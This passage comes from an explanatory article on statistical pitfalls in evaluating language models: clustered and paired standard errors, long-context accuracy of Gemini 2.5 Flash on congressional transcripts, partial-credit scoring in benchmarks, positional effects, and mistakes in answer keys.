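Ignoring such grouping is a common mistake in evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

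McCammon calculated a 95% confidence interval of 96.3% to 97.9% for Flash's exact accuracy of 97.1% on ten transcripts. That run avoided repeated tries, but the calculation treats all 1,800 passages as independent, even though many come from the same transcript. Flash scored 95.7% on the five House transcripts and 98.6% on the five Senate transcripts, a difference of nearly four standard errors by the same method. Accuracy therefore seems to vary between transcripts, so an interval meant to cover new ones should be wider.

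### What a paired test would need

The standard errors in the table are probably too pessimistic in one respect. McCammon used the same passages for all eight layouts, and a passage that is hard in one layout is likely to be hard in another. A paired test takes advantage of this. The evaluator averages the three tries at each passage, subtracts one layout's average from the other's, and calculates

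standard error = standard deviation of the 60 differences / √60

This also deals with the repeated tries, because each passage contributes one number. But it requires results for each passage, and McCammon published only totals. The five-answer lead on exact accuracy could come from very different sets of results:

- Sentence-middle might get one more try right than JSON on each of five passages, with equal scores on the other 55. The standard error would be 1.2 points, and the 2.8-point lead would be significant.
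- Sentence-middle might get all three tries right on 12 passages where JSON gets none, while JSON does the same on 10 others and gets one extra try right on another passage. The lead would still be five answers, but the standard error would be 7.9 points.

To confirm the reversal, an evaluator would have to run the test twice, once to show that sentence-middle leads on exact accuracy and once to show that JSON leads on adjusted accuracy. The weaker claim that JSON gains more than sentence-middle from credit for near misses is also uncertain. JSON had 51 off-by-one errors and sentence-middle had 38, a difference of 7.2 points with an unpaired standard error of at least 4.5.

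Picking out the one reversed pair after seeing all the results can also make a chance result look like a real difference. If none of the 28 pairs truly differed, an evaluator who tested each at the usual 5% level would expect one or two significant results. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that tests every pair and adjusts for the number of tests. It can also resample all the answers to a question together to account for repeated tries. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test to three or more systems, so an evaluator could first check whether the three layouts differ at all.

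Detecting a difference as small as 2.8 points would take many more passages, about 1,600 for an 80% chance if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.4. McCammon used close to that number on ten transcripts, but with only one layout.

### Contexts of up to 900,000 tokens

The scoring rule affects conclusions about context length more. McCammon combined the text of three sessions of Congress, including a 25-hour Senate speech by Cory Booker, and cut the result to nine lengths from 100,000 to 900,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated limit is just over a million tokens, searched each one without reasoning, using prompts with the best layout.

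At each length, two runs drew separate sets of passages, with six passages of each of the usual five sizes and three tries at each. That again makes 180 trials on 60 passages. McCammon did this once with verbatim quotations and once with altered ones, and describes the results approximately:

| Context length | Verbatim, exact | Verbatim, adjusted | Altered, exact | Altered, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
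| Up to 400,000 | above 95% | above 95% | about 85% | above 92% |
| 500,000 | 87% | above 94% | at least 87% | above 92% |
| 800,000 | not stated | above 94% | not stated | above 92% |
| 900,000 | 84% | below 90% | 69% | 76% |

From the exact scores for verbatim quotations alone, Flash appears to start weakening after 400,000 tokens and then decline slowly. The adjusted scores suggest that it works well up to 800,000 tokens and then gets worse abruptly. A podcast producer would choose the lower limit, while a person searching by hand would choose the higher one. Response time and cost double between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, so even the person searching has a reason to keep the context short.

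Each score also shows differences that the other doesn't. Between 500,000 and 900,000 tokens, exact accuracy on verbatim quotations falls by only 3 points, a difference of five or six trials. Over the same range, off-by-one errors fall from more than 7% of answers to less than 6%, while misses rise from less than 6% to more than 10%. This makes the answers much less useful to someone searching by hand, which the small drop in exact accuracy doesn't show.

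With altered quotations, accuracy falls at 900,000 tokens almost entirely because Flash misses more passages. Adjusted accuracy, which is also the location rate, drops by at least 16 points. The boundary rate is 69/76, or 91%, compared with between 85% and 92% at the shorter lengths. Fixing the boundaries would recover only 7 of the 31 points lost to errors.

The 16-point drop is at least 2.4 times its standard error even if the three tries always agree, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the dip at 500,000 tokens is weaker. Flash did no worse there on altered quotations than on verbatim ones, even though verbatim ones should be easier, and McCammon attributes this to random variation. The two tasks used separate draws of passages, so the verbatim run may have included some unusually hard ones.

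The 900,000-token context may differ from the shorter ones in content as well as length. McCammon lists the Booker session first and elsewhere gives its length as 859,082 tokens. If the sessions were joined in that order, the 900,000-token context could be the only one that includes text from the two House debates. Repeating the test with the sessions in a different order would show whether the drop depends on length alone.

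### Partial credit on other tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 show similar effects on tasks other than finding timestamps. In these tasks, a near miss is an answer with some parts missing, rather than one that is a step away from the target.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, asked models to explain something from only one perspective, such as the economic causes of the fall of Rome. They built the questions from physics, biology and history textbooks, and mapped the valid explanations as chains of one to three steps. Another model then judged which chains each response contained. Recall is the share of the requested chains that appear in the response, and precision is the share of the response's chains that belong to the requested perspective.

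Under the main scoring rule, a chain counts only if the response includes every step. Average recall for three models fell by 34.4 points between one-step and three-step questions, even though the prompt supplied the relevant facts. Kim and Kim then rescored the same responses with partial credit, so that two steps out of three earned two-thirds of a point. This reduced the fall to 13.6 points, which means most of the apparent difficulty with longer explanations came from requiring every step.

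The *p*^*L* formula for exact match predicts an effect of this kind. A model completes a three-step chain with probability *p*³ but earns an average partial score of *p*. The table compares that prediction with the results, assuming that one-step scores are the same under both rules:

| Model | One step | Three steps, all or nothing | Three steps, partial credit | Partial credit if steps were independent |
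|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 60.9% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 62.5% | 82.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 91.3% | 56.5% | 75.5% | 82.7% |

GPT-5 fits the prediction almost exactly. Gemma received less partial credit than it would have if it had missed steps independently, so its missing steps were more concentrated in the same chains. Even with partial credit, all three models lost more than ten points on the longer explanations, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole decline.

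The scoring rule also doesn't explain the low precision, which stayed between 43% and 54% under both rules, with no consistent change as the chains got longer. A response that covered every valid explanation, requested or not, would have a precision of about 41%. The models included material the user had asked them to leave out, and partial credit for incomplete chains doesn't correct that.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used partial credit to rank AI agents on 46 long computer tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline. For each task, a program checks several subtasks and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. An agent passes if it scores at least 0.95. Each of the 17 models attempted every task once.

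Across these models, the pass rate and the average score had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Many models tied on pass rate, but most of the disagreement must come from pairs of models that the two measures put in opposite orders. If the average score had only separated tied models, the correlation would have been about 0.98, assuming Li and colleagues used the 0.95 threshold.

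The average score is most useful when few models pass anything. When the pass mark was raised to a perfect score of 1, ten of the 17 models tied at zero. Near misses, which Li and colleagues define as scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, were more common than passes, at 90 runs against 50. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed no tasks at 0.95 but had five near misses, with a best score of 0.94. Its pass rate would be zero, the same as that of a model that made no progress on any task.

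But an average score can separate models more finely than the data justify. The four models that passed one task each had averages between 0.27 and 0.32. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 across the 46 tasks, the standard error of its average would be 0.04, nearly as large as that whole range. The order of those four could easily change on a different set of tasks. The models also predate OpenAI's GPT-6, so their pass rates are an outdated measure of what agents can do.

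### Averages over different positions

Separate counts of exact matches, off-by-one errors and misses are averaged over the whole text, so they don't show whether errors are concentrated in one part of it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position on a reasoning task in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a context filled with other problems and their worked solutions. With 64,000 tokens of context, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle.

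A test with equal numbers of problems at the two positions would give a score of 52%, which doesn't reflect the model's performance at either position. Counting near misses wouldn't have helped, because 98% of the model's wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem. Such an answer would be numerically close to the right one only by coincidence.

Each condition had only 50 problems, but an 88-point gap is far too large to be noise. The result depends heavily on the filler text. When the filler was unrelated encyclopedia and news articles, the same model did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Newer models were less affected by worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy in the middle was within 4 points of accuracy at the end for three of the four that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested, but 32 points lower for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. When the filler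 was unanswered problems, all four did clearly worse in the middle.

Position can also affect how models rank on timestamps. In JSON with the query first, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-5 mini by nearly 8 points overall on exact accuracy. In the first third of the transcript, GPT-5 mini led by 57 to 56 out of 60, but in the last third Flash led by 53 to 38. An evaluator who sampled passages only from the opening of the debate would have found no meaningful difference between the two models.

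McCammon reports exact accuracy for each third of the transcript but doesn't break down the off-by-one errors by third. A table of exact matches, off-by-one errors and misses for each third would show whether the errors late in the transcript are mostly off by one or complete misses. With 20 passages in each third, the counts would be rough, but they could still reveal a difference as large as Flash's lead in the last third.

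### Wrong answer keys and too few repeats

Every scoring rule depends on the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares open models hosted by different companies against a reference copy of each model. Its long-context test has 25 questions, each with about 100,000 tokens of text. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two of them. Under the old answers, a model that got both questions right every time would have lost 8 points.

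The same revision raised the number of tries at each question from 10 to 25, and the average 95% confidence interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The extra tries alone should have narrowed it to about ±3.0, so the corrected answers or the updated grading model may also have helped. Artificial Analysis warns that the earlier noise in this test could have hidden real differences in the other two parts of the index, which cover tool use and scientific reasoning.

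These intervals reflect variation between tries, not the choice of questions. That suits the index, because every host runs the same model on the same 25 questions. They are a poor basis for claims about long-context ability in general, since even thousands of tries wouldn't show how the models would do on different questions.

In a timestamp test, a mistake in the answer key can create near misses. If the key for one of McCammon's 60 passages started a sentence too late, a model that found the true start every time would get three off-by-one errors in 180 trials, or 1.7%. That equals the average off-by-one rate of the Gemini models in the best layout. Nothing in the paper suggests that the key has such a mistake, but an evaluator could check by looking for passages on which several otherwise accurate models return the same "wrong" boundary, then listening to the recording.
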